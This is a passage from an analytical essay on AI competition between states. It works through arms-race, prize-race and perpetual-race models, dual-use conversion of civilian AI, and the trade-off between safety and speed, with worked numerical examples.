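Growth rates can also be misleading. By some estimates, venture investment in dual-use AI in the EU rose by about 80% between 2024 and 2025. But American investment in defense technology is still about three times that of all European NATO countries combined. At that ratio, 27% growth in the United States adds as much money as 80% growth in Europe. The two figures also cover different countries, since Britain and Turkey belong to NATO but not to the EU.

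Exchange rates can make spending appear to change when no government or company has changed its plans. The EU's €381 billion is worth $400 billion at $1.05 to the euro and $446 billion at $1.17. A fitted model might treat that difference as a European reaction to American spending. Mixing up currencies can also distort the figures. Bego puts a new European defense fund, DTCP's Liberty Fund, at $500 million, while the title of DTCP's press release gives €500 million, which would be $585 million at the higher rate.

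For China, the choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power matters more. Suppose a hypothetical Chinese AI program costs 72 billion yuan. At a market rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is $10 billion. But if 4 yuan buy as much in China as a dollar buys in the United States, the program is equivalent to $18 billion of American spending. The market rate is better for imported chips, and the purchasing-power rate is better for local salaries and buildings. If half the money goes to each, the program is equivalent to about $14 billion.

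### Counting civilian AI as military capability

A *dual-use* technology has both civilian and military applications. Almost every general purpose technology is dual-use, but a dual-use technology need not be general purpose. A rocket engine can launch satellites or warheads, yet it has few uses in the rest of the economy.

Bego describes dual-use AI as a spectrum. Commercial cloud services, on which military systems also run, are at the civilian end. Language models fall in between, since armed forces adapt them for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Systems such as AI-enabled targeting for drones are at the military end, although even these may have civilian uses, for example in monitoring remote oil and gas installations.

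A rival has to decide how much of this spectrum to treat as a threat. A simple way to include that judgment in an arms-race model is to suppose that the rival sees a total of

M + sC

where *M* is the country's military capability, *C* is its civilian capability and *s* is the conversion share. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real country:

| Situation | Rival assumes s = 0.1 | Rival assumes s = 0.3 |
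|---|---|---|
| At the start (M = 20, C = 500) | 70 | 170 |
| Civilian capability grows by 30% | 85 | 215 |
| Military capability falls by half | 60 | 160 |

With a conversion share of 0.1, the rival sees 70 units at the start, of which 50 are civilian. If the civilian industry then grows by 30%, the rival sees 85, although nobody has made a military decision. The rival would also see 85 if it raised its estimate of the conversion share to 0.13 and the industry stayed the same size.

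A larger disagreement about the conversion share can outweigh any of these changes. A rival that assumes a share of 0.3 sees 170 units at the start, more than twice as many as one that assumes 0.1. It would also be harder to reassure, because if the country gave up half of its military capability, this rival would see the country's total fall by only 6%.

Civilian growth can also keep a Richardson system growing when it would otherwise settle down. Take two identical countries, each with a military level of *x* and a civilian stock of *C*. If each reacts to its rival's military level plus a share of its rival's civilian stock, the equation for both is:

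dx/dt = k(x + sC) − ax + g

When *C* is constant, the extra term, *ksC*, has the same effect as a larger grievance. In the earlier example, where *k* is 0.3, *a* is 0.4 and *g* is 10, both countries settled at 100. With a civilian stock of 500 and a conversion share of 0.1, they settle at 250.

Now suppose that the civilian stock grows at a steady rate, *r*. To see where this leads, try a solution in which arms are a fixed fraction, *z*, of the civilian stock, so that x = zC. Arms then also grow at the rate *r*, which means that dx/dt = rzC. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *C* gives:

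rz = kz + ks − az + g/C

As *C* grows, *g*/*C* shrinks toward zero. Solving for *z* without that term gives:

z = ks/(a + r − k)

In a stable system of this kind, *a* is greater than *k*, so *z* is positive. Whatever level the countries start from, their arms eventually approach this fraction of the civilian stock and grow at the same rate as commerce. If the civilian stock in the example grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously, the fraction is 0.15. Two countries that start with 100 units of arms each would each have about 276 after ten years and 644 after twenty. If the two civilian stocks grew at different rates, both countries' arms would eventually grow at the faster rate.

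Commercial growth can therefore look like an arms race. Growth in the earlier runaway case, in which both reaction coefficients were 0.5, also approaches 10% a year, so an analyst with only the military totals might be unable to tell the two apart. Restoring stability in the runaway case would require the countries to react less strongly to each other. Their reactions are already weak enough in the commercial case, where a government could do more by convincing its rival that its civilian AI will remain civilian. A lower conversion share would mean fewer arms at every date, though only a share of zero would stop the growth completely.

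This result assumes that governments count their rival's civilian AI as a threat but ignore their own. If each country instead subtracted its own convertible capability from its rival's, equal civilian growth would cancel out and both would settle at 100 again.

Civilian growth can raise AI spending in two countries at the same time, even if neither reacts to the other. For example, spending will rise in both if better chips make AI more profitable everywhere. A correlation between their spending is therefore not enough to show that either is responding to the other.

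### The merging of civil and military AI

Supporters of the action-reaction view can reply that the line between military and civilian capability is disappearing. Bego documents the rise of what the paper calls "patriotic tech" in the United States. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed an open letter against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program to speed up the military's use of AI, and the company limited its involvement. By 2026, several large technology companies were openly taking part in such work. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its 3 million staff secure access to commercial AI models, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

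In China, close ties between companies and the armed forces are older and more formal. Under civil-military fusion, the state expects private companies to contribute directly to military modernization. The Chinese military now bases some of its experiments with autonomous drones on DeepSeek's commercial AI models.

Bego reports that policymakers in Washington often cite civil-military fusion as a reason for export controls on chips. They see nearly all Chinese technology as dual-use, because the state can call on any company for help. This amounts to assuming a conversion share close to one. In the illustration above, a rival that assumed a share of exactly one would count 520 units at the start, while one that assumed 0.1 would count 70. Bego expects that similar suspicions may spread to companies from other countries as more governments cultivate national champions.

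If these suspicions are right, a rival responds to what a company's data centers could do, even if the company built them for profit. An action-reaction model could then apply to commercial spending, provided that governments have some way of responding. A government can restrict exports or subsidize its own industry, but it cannot simply order private investors to match a foreign company.

A conversion share near one still seems too high for the United States, where companies sometimes refuse to cooperate. In March 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of a dispute over how the government could use the company's models. Anthropic's resistance suggests that civilian AI does not convert automatically, but the Pentagon's response may discourage other companies from resisting.

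A single conversion share may also be too crude. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a forum in the journal *Geopolitics*, replaces the idea of one AI arms race with several overlapping competitions in which AI assists nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. A commercial model that can write software may be useful in cyber operations almost immediately, but using it in combat aircraft would require new sensors, testing and training, so the conversion share there would be lower.

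Military spending can have domestic causes too, so the merging of civil and military AI does not clearly favor the action-reaction view. British ministers have promoted a "defense dividend", the growth and jobs they hope higher military spending will bring. Other governments see military AI as a way to cope with shortages of personnel, time and money. Bego finds that such structural weaknesses explain governments' ambitions in military AI as often as a wish to be at the technological frontier does. South Korea stays in constant readiness because of North Korea, but its success as an arms exporter has also given its companies commercial reasons to develop dual-use technology.

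Foreign threats still matter in Bego's account, but a model of American and Chinese AI spending would leave some of them out. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a major cause of the recent interest in defense technology, especially in Europe. Japan subsidizes domestic cloud computing to rely less on foreign providers. In Richardson's model, a country builds more because a hostile neighbor has more, whereas Japan is responding to its dependence on other countries, including friendly ones.

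A sharp fall in the value of AI companies would test the domestic view. Bego notes that investors are becoming more skeptical that spending on the most advanced models will bring the promised returns. The Bennett School essay gives a historical reason for caution, since electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. If profit drives AI spending, a loss of investor confidence should reduce it, whatever China is doing. But Bego suggests that strategic concerns could pressure governments to prop up the market. If Washington rescued AI companies to stay ahead of China, spending that began for commercial reasons would continue because of the rivalry.

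## The finish-line view: states race for a decisive lead

A government that rescues its AI companies to stay ahead of a rival must think that being ahead is worth the money. The finish-line view is based on the *prize race* model, in which a large and lasting reward for being first drives the competition.

Some people expect such a reward from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or from *superintelligence*, AI far beyond that level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief that the country that develops AGI first could dominate the world. It quotes a blunt version from US President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

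### From patents to AI

Economists developed mathematical models of prize races in the late 1970s and the 1980s to study companies competing for a patent. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury assumed that each firm makes a one-time investment in research, which determines its *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that it makes the discovery if it has not already done so. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.2 per year has about an 18% chance of succeeding within a year. The first firm to succeed gets the patent, and the race ends. Loury found that when more firms enter, each invests less but the discovery comes sooner.

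Jennifer Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) let firms adjust their spending as the race went on. Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), divided the race into steps, so that one firm could be ahead of the other. In their model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together. A follower that is far behind may almost give up, whereas in Richardson's equations a country builds faster the more its rival has. A country that invests little in AI might therefore be discouraged rather than content with its position.

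### A contest for a prize of 100

A *contest function* gives each side's chance of winning for any combination of efforts. In the simplest one, if A spends *x* and B spends *y*, A wins with probability x/(x + y). The formula follows from Loury's approach if each side's hazard rate is proportional to its spending.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each country. A's expected gain is:

100x/(x + y) − x

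An extra unit of spending is worthwhile for A as long as it adds more than one unit to the first term. At A's best response, it adds exactly one, so 100y/(x + y)² = 1. Solving for *x* gives:

x = 10√y − y

B faces the same problem, so in equilibrium the two spend the same amount. Setting *y* equal to *x* gives *x* = 25, so each country spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100 and comes out 25 ahead on average. If both had spent only 1, each would still have had an even chance and would have come out 49 ahead on average.

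A's best response rises and then falls as B spends more. If B spends 4, A should spend 16. If B spends 25, A should also spend 25, but if B spends 64, A should drop back to 16, because winning has become too expensive. Near the equilibrium, A hardly reacts to changes in B's spending. If B goes from 25 to 30, A's best response only falls from 25 to about 24.8.

This complicates any test of whether one state's spending responds to another's. Rivalry accounts for nearly all the spending in this example, because either country could win the prize for almost nothing if it had no rival. Yet a researcher who looked for a reaction to small changes in the rival's budget would find almost none and might conclude that the spending had domestic causes.

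Models of AI races often use a logistic contest function instead, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' performance. If side A leads by *d*, its odds of winning are e^(md) to 1, where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1, A wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and 73% of the time if *m* is 10. If *m* is zero, each side has a 50% chance whatever the lead. As *m* grows, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%.

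### Trading safety for speed

The best-known AI race model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and can improve its performance by taking less care, which raises the risk that its AI will cause a disaster for everyone. The team with the best performance always wins.

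Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted this model to two states and added luck, using the logistic contest function. Each state chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety level. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the *enmity* between the two states if its rival wins safely. An enmity of 1 means a state regards its rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster.

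In the simplest case, the race is extremely decisive and both capabilities are public. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.8, a state that is 0.8 ahead chooses complete safety. If its lead is 0.4, it accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and if its lead is 0.08, it accepts a 90% chance.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that when enmity is high, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that this depends on how decisive the race is. States take more risks when they can see that they are close in capability, and fewer when they can see that they are far apart. In their main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6 and safer when it is lower. Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more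 dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then improves the chance of winning by more.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the model. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how uncertainty about capabilities can speed up a race. But the United States kept building after it learned of its lead, and had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965. In prize-race models, a state has less reason to hurry once it knows it is far ahead, so this later build-up seems to fit the domestic view better.

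In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when a state that is behind will gamble. In their model, two states gradually and unpredictably gain knowledge of a technology. In each period, each state can wait to learn more, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying a more powerful version raises both the chance of winning and the chance of a disaster. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets minus the level of enmity.

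Suppose the laggard's best version has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. For simplicity, assume the laggard is sure to lose unless this attempt succeeds. With an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and deploying is worth −0.11 − (0.5 × 0.6) = −0.41, so the laggard deploys. With an enmity of 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and deploying is worth −0.21, so it waits.

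A laggard cuts corners when it badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology. In that case, catching up can reduce the risk of disaster, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it holds back while behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both can refrain while one is behind. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

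The follower in the patent models is discouraged because it has to spend its own money to catch up. The laggard here is reckless because it can gain speed by giving up safety, and its rival bears half the resulting harm.

The models also largely leave out investment. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat budgets as fixed, on the grounds that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets much. Stafford and colleagues omit the cost of effort altogether. Both models are about how carefully states develop AI with the resources they have, so they do not predict how many data centers anyone will build.

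*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer, although its players are AI companies, not states. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to put into making their AI more capable during a takeoff period. This period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them would wipe out all three.

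In Gan's baseline scenario, companies that race put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and run a 6% risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose the 50% share, so these figures are not forecasts.

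### Racing at an expected loss

A state might be expected to stop racing if the potential disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not. Two states can each choose when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays an investment cost, *I*, and with probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*. The follower receives a share, *S*, of that value, and the leader keeps the rest. If the AGI is unsafe, both states lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

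Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two options. The state prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], regardless of the size of the disaster.

Suppose that AGI has an even chance of being safe, *D* is 100, *I* is 10 and the follower gets nothing. Each state prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 20, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 80, the leader expects to lose 20 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each state would rather deploy first. Making the disaster ten times worse would raise both losses by 450 and leave the choice unchanged.

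A state that trusts its own AGI more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, deploying first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 10. In this example, that covers the whole investment cost, so the state would prefer leading to following however little AGI was worth. A worse potential disaster would then make it more eager to deploy.

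Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that if a state holds back, its rival deploys immediately, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would also wait, neither state would lose anything for now, which is better than an expected loss of 20. Tan defends the assumption by pointing out that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Even so, a delay could be useful, because in Tan's model AGI becomes safer as states spend longer on safety research.

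*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect among firms. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic. Adding competitors increases both speed and risk. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

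That reasoning carries over to states, which could not escape a global catastrophe by staying out of the race either. The critical size is harder to transfer because the number of competitors is unclear. There are two leading states, which might be few enough for the competition to be worthwhile, but each contains several companies that also race one another, so the relevant number may be larger. States would probably also accept a worse gamble than firms, because a state that drops out might lose its security if its rival succeeds, while a firm would lose a business opportunity.

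The remedies also differ between companies and states. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidating an industry can sometimes help. A government could merge its own AI companies, but this remedy isn't available for rival states such as the United States and China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Tan because its model lets the states choose between racing and pausing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe.

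If the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for *C* in one of the cases it examines. When *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, in which each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state has a large lead, it may pause while the laggard races.

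The prospect of a catastrophe therefore does deter racing in this model if the catastrophe is severe enough. Pausing makes the rival more likely to win, but it also makes the winner more likely to have been careful, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out. "Pausing" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and builds superintelligence without any risk.

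### The case against a finish line

All these results assume that the leader wins a prize. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line and that being ahead brings small and temporary gains. They see military AI as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no equivalent of the Moon landing, whereas the White House's AI Action Plan compares the competition to the space race.

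According to one argument, a country could turn a military lead into a lasting victory only by permanently disabling its rival, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. If so, the endpoint is domination, and building the most advanced AI is only a means to it. A government that did not intend to attack or coerce its rival would have no endpoint to race toward.

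Their second argument is that faster progress by the leader can help the follower, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models.

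Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to industrial capacity, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. But AI also runs on advanced chips. The United States has far more computing power than China, and a state that steals a design still needs the hardware to run it at scale. If designs leak, states may compete over chips and electricity instead of ideas.

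The value of a lead also depends on whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that advanced AI could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable an impenetrable missile defense. A state that achieved either could coerce its rival without fear of retaliation. They also cite James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those backed by superintelligence. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) raises the possibility that AGI would mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If so, being first would offer little protection.

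Arbel and Tokson are less dismissive of superintelligence. They concede that its strategic advantages are "potentially enormous" and object mainly that deploying it before anyone can control it would be reckless. Their objection is a reason not to race, but it leaves open the possibility that the winner would gain a decisive lead.

### Could AI research make a lead last?

The main argument that a lead would last is that AI can speed up AI research. Better AI would then help build still better AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*.

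Faster progress would widen the leader's advantage in capability even if its head start in time stayed the same. Suppose that two countries follow the same path, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. A gap that large might give the leader a brief opportunity to secure a permanent advantage, for example by disabling its rival's weapons or data centers.

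The head start could also grow. If AI systems do the research, a country with more chips can run more of them, so any lead in computing power becomes a lead in research speed. Leaks would shrink the head start.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would be fast enough to give one state a decisive lead. They point out that diminishing returns are normal in technology, that large increases in computing power have brought only modest improvements in AI, and that hardware and electricity will eventually limit progress. China may have an advantage in electricity. They think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

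There are some signs that the process has begun. Rendall and colleagues point to the crucial role of AI coding agents in building AI, which they regard as arguably an early stage of self-improvement. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. This is a forecast about technology in general, not about one country's lead over another.

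The size of the gap would depend on the pace of progress. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, a developer six months ahead would have models that could handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's models could. This would be a substantial advantage, but far smaller than the 64-fold gap in the extreme example.

The gap in capability could also open late. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up research as it improves, so a company needs about 15 months to get halfway through the takeoff period's gains in capability and only three more to finish. A rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. Gan assumes this acceleration rather than estimating it from data.

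Any essential tasks that AI cannot do would limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only twice as fast. If AI did 95%, it would be 20 times as fast. Experiments also take time to run, even if AI designs them.

A fast, self-reinforcing acceleration is therefore possible, but it would not be enough to make a lead last. The lead would also depend on how quickly rivals could copy the advances and how long the leader needed to turn its discoveries into weapons and industry. Skeptics cited by Rendall and colleagues expect this second delay to slow the economic effects of AI.

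### If the prize is smaller, temporary or one-sided

A smaller prize means less racing in each of the models. The table shows the examples above with a smaller prize. In Gan's formula, halving the prize's share of the companies' total stakes has the same effect as making the contest half as decisive.

| Model | Change in the prize | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple contest | Value falls from 100 to 20 | Each side's spending falls from 25 to 5 |
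| Emery-Xu and colleagues (lead of 0.4) | Enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | Risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero |
| Gan | Prize's share of the stakes halves | Share of computing power for capability research falls from 50% to 8% |
| Tan | Follower's share rises from 0 to 25% | States prefer to lead only if AGI is worth 40, up from 20 |
| Roussel and colleagues | Winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7 | A joint pause is stable if catastrophe costs 0.8, down from 1.6 |

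In Tan's model, a moderately smaller prize does not remove the danger. The follower would have to receive about 45% of the benefits to close the suicide region in the example. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024) also suggests that a "second prize" may be important. In the simple contest, a second prize of 40 would leave the two countries competing for the difference of 60, and each would spend 15.

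Leaks can have a similar effect. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real leaks are slower and less complete, so some incentive to race would remain.

A temporary lead is also worth less than a permanent one. If being ahead is worth 5 a year and governments discount the future at 5% a year, a permanent lead is worth 5/0.05 = 100. If the rival catches up at a hazard rate of 0.5 per year, or after two years on average, adding that rate to the discount rate reduces the lead's value to 5/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9. Each side would then spend 2.3 to win it. However, the countries could compete for the lead again after it changed hands, and the race would then have no finish line.

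If only one government believes in the prize, the effect depends on the model. In the simple contest, if the prize is worth 100 to A and 20 to B, and each knows the other's view, A spends about 14 and B about 3. A spends less than the 25 it would spend against another believer because it can win more cheaply against B.

A single state that believes in a decisive lead can do more damage in Roussel and colleagues' model. Suppose two equally capable states both put the loss from a catastrophe at 1.2, but A puts the winner's advantage at 1 and B puts it at 0.7. A races whatever B does. B would pause if A did, but it prefers racing to pausing alone, so both race.

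This may be close to the actual situation. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many American politicians say a race is already under way. They urge the United States not to provoke China into such a race.

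## The endless-competition view: states compete for position, not a final prize

If a lead in AI benefits a country only while it lasts, the country has a reason to keep spending after it moves ahead. A company with the best product in a fast-changing industry is in a similar position, since it earns more than its rivals this year but may not next year. Economists have modeled this kind of competition since the 1980s by extending models of patent races so that there is always another innovation to pursue. These *perpetual races* have no endpoint, so modelers don't need an assumption about a decisive breakthrough.

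### Modeling a race that never ends

A perpetual race has an *infinite horizon*, meaning the rivals always expect another round. They still value earlier gains more than later ones, so modelers multiply each gain by a discount factor once for every year of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a gain of 100 next year is worth 95 today, and the same gain in twenty years is worth about 36. A benefit of 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 today.

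A modeler also needs a *state variable*, a number that describes the state of the competition (here "state" means a condition, not a country). In most models of perpetual races, this number is the gap between the rivals. A strategy specifies how much to spend at each gap, such as 30 when even, 20 when ahead and 10 when behind. Two such strategies form a *Markov perfect equilibrium* if neither side could do better by changing its own strategy, whatever the current gap. The past affects spending only through the current gap, so a country that is two months ahead spends the same amount whether its lead has just shrunk from a year or grown from nothing.

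This restriction excludes grudges and threats. That can be useful, as the economist Rasmusen explains in *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989), because a model that allows such threats predicts very little. When there is no last round, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any behavior by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. In the experiments in *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015), however, players responded both to the current state and to what others had recently done.

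### Who tries harder?

Rasmusen modeled a rivalry to find out whether the follower tries harder than the leader. Two players compete for shares of a fixed benefit. Each is ahead, even or behind, and can move only one place at a time. As in Harris and Vickers's patent race, both try hardest when they are even, and otherwise the leader tries harder than the follower.

An example with two years left shows why. If country A spends *a* and country B spends *b*, let A's chance of moving up a place be 0.25 + 0.1(√a − √b), and its chance of moving down be 0.25 − 0.1(√a − √b). Each place is worth 5 at the start of the final year and another 20 at the end of it. The best choices are:

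| | Each country, if even | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Final year | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the final year, two even countries can each gain or lose a place. A leader can only defend its place and a follower can only gain one, so each has half as much at stake and, under these formulas, spends a quarter as much.

In the first year, both countries know that they will spend heavily next year if they are even. A leader that stays ahead gets a better position and spends 3 less next year, so staying ahead is worth 23. A follower that catches up gets a better position but spends 3 more, so catching up is worth only 17.

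Rasmusen extended the result to longer contests but noted a flaw in the proof and later abandoned the draft, so the two-period result is more secure. The result also depends on gradual movement. Rasmusen showed that if a follower can jump straight into the lead, both sides may try equally hard however large the gap between them. So for AI, it matters whether a country can overtake its rival with one new idea or first has to match what the rival already has.

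Philippe Aghion and several co-authors developed models of *step-by-step innovation*, in which a firm must catch up before it can overtake. In these models, effort depends on how fiercely two equal firms compete. The table shows a simple case in which a leader earns 10 a year and a follower earns nothing:

| Competition between equals | Each earns when even | Gain from moving ahead | Gain from catching up |
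|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Full | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Fiercer competition gives evenly matched rivals more reason to escape it by moving ahead, but gives a follower less reason to catch up. The follower still has some incentive to catch up under full competition, because it must draw level before it can take the lead.

For states, the closest equivalent to fierce competition is the belief that parity is dangerous. Two governments that feel safe as equals have little reason to seek a lead. If each fears that the other is about to pull ahead, both will spend heavily while they are equal, and a country that falls behind may see little point in only restoring parity.

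A discouraged follower may also change its methods. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews studies a race in which firms can also use a "crazy" innovation technology. When this technology becomes cheaper, a follower that is far behind tries harder, but one that is only slightly behind tries less hard because falling far behind would hurt it less.

In two other models, effort is greatest at different gaps. In 1991, the economist Reiko Aoki published a model of what she called an "endless race". Rasmusen describes a 1988 version in which a follower can earn profits only if its technology is close enough to the leader's. A firm earns nothing, a share of a two-firm market, or monopoly profits. The stakes are therefore high near the gap at which the follower drops out, because one more success would give the leader a monopoly.

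In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) measures the gap between two firms by the difference in the number of innovations they have introduced. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to have a chance of securing a durable lead. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to keep its rival from getting out of reach. Competition in this model is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest.

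These models differ on how the American lead in computing power affects spending. In Rasmusen's model, both countries would spend more if China caught up. Hörner's model allows for heavy spending now, as the United States tries to make its lead last and China tries to prevent that.

In a perpetual race, a country's reaction to its rival's advance depends on the gap between them, whereas in Richardson's equations an American advance always speeds up China's build-up. In Rasmusen's model, a Chinese advance that closed the gap would raise spending in both countries, and an American advance from parity would lower it in both. A statistical test that estimates a single reaction coefficient could miss both effects.

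### Perpetual races in the laboratory

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, tested this kind of competition with human subjects. The races had no fixed end, progress depended partly on luck, and there were several prizes instead of one. The experiment drew on the models of Aoki and Hörner and on Harris and Vickers's patent race. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether competition continues or one side gains a lasting lead and total investment falls.

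The subjects responded much less to these changes than the theory predicts. An earlier version of the paper, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports that the races tended toward entrenched leadership in three of the four treatments; the fourth was a control. The subjects invested most when the race was close, and on average they invested too much.

Breitmoser and colleagues found that the high investment in close races had little to do with rivalry concerns, or caring about winning for its own sake. They could explain it with *quantal response equilibrium*, which replaces the sharp best responses of standard game theory with smoother ones (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, 2018). In this equilibrium, players choose better options more often, but not always, and expect others to do the same. A player who can earn 10 from one option and 9 from another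 will often pick the second, but will rarely do so if it earns only 1.

Results from other experiments are mostly consistent for close races but less so for leaders. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that tied players invested the most, followed by leaders and then followers, although their races had a finish line. They also review earlier experiments. In 2002, Daniel Zizzo found that leaders did not invest more than followers. In 2018, Aghion and colleagues found that more competition increased investment by neck-and-neck players and reduced it among laggards, as the step-by-step model predicts.

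In *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance*, Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues (2008) gave some subjects an initial cost advantage, which tended to reinforce itself. Subjects also invested more than the equilibrium level, which strengthened the tendency toward dominance.

Entrenchment is not inevitable, however. *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) models two firms that can invest in better technology as it becomes available. The typical equilibrium involves leapfrogging, in which a high-cost firm overtakes its rival and leads only for a while. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) proposes a theory of how leadership may also cycle between countries. One possible cause is that a country with long experience of an old technology has little reason to adopt a new one that is no better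 at first. A less experienced country gives up less by switching, and gains if the new technology later improves.

The experiments are evidence about whether people behave as the models assume. They are weaker evidence about governments, whose decisions involve many people and can put lives at risk. If the results carry over to governments, the AI competition may be most expensive while the two countries are close and become cheaper once one has a secure lead.

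### Waste without reaction

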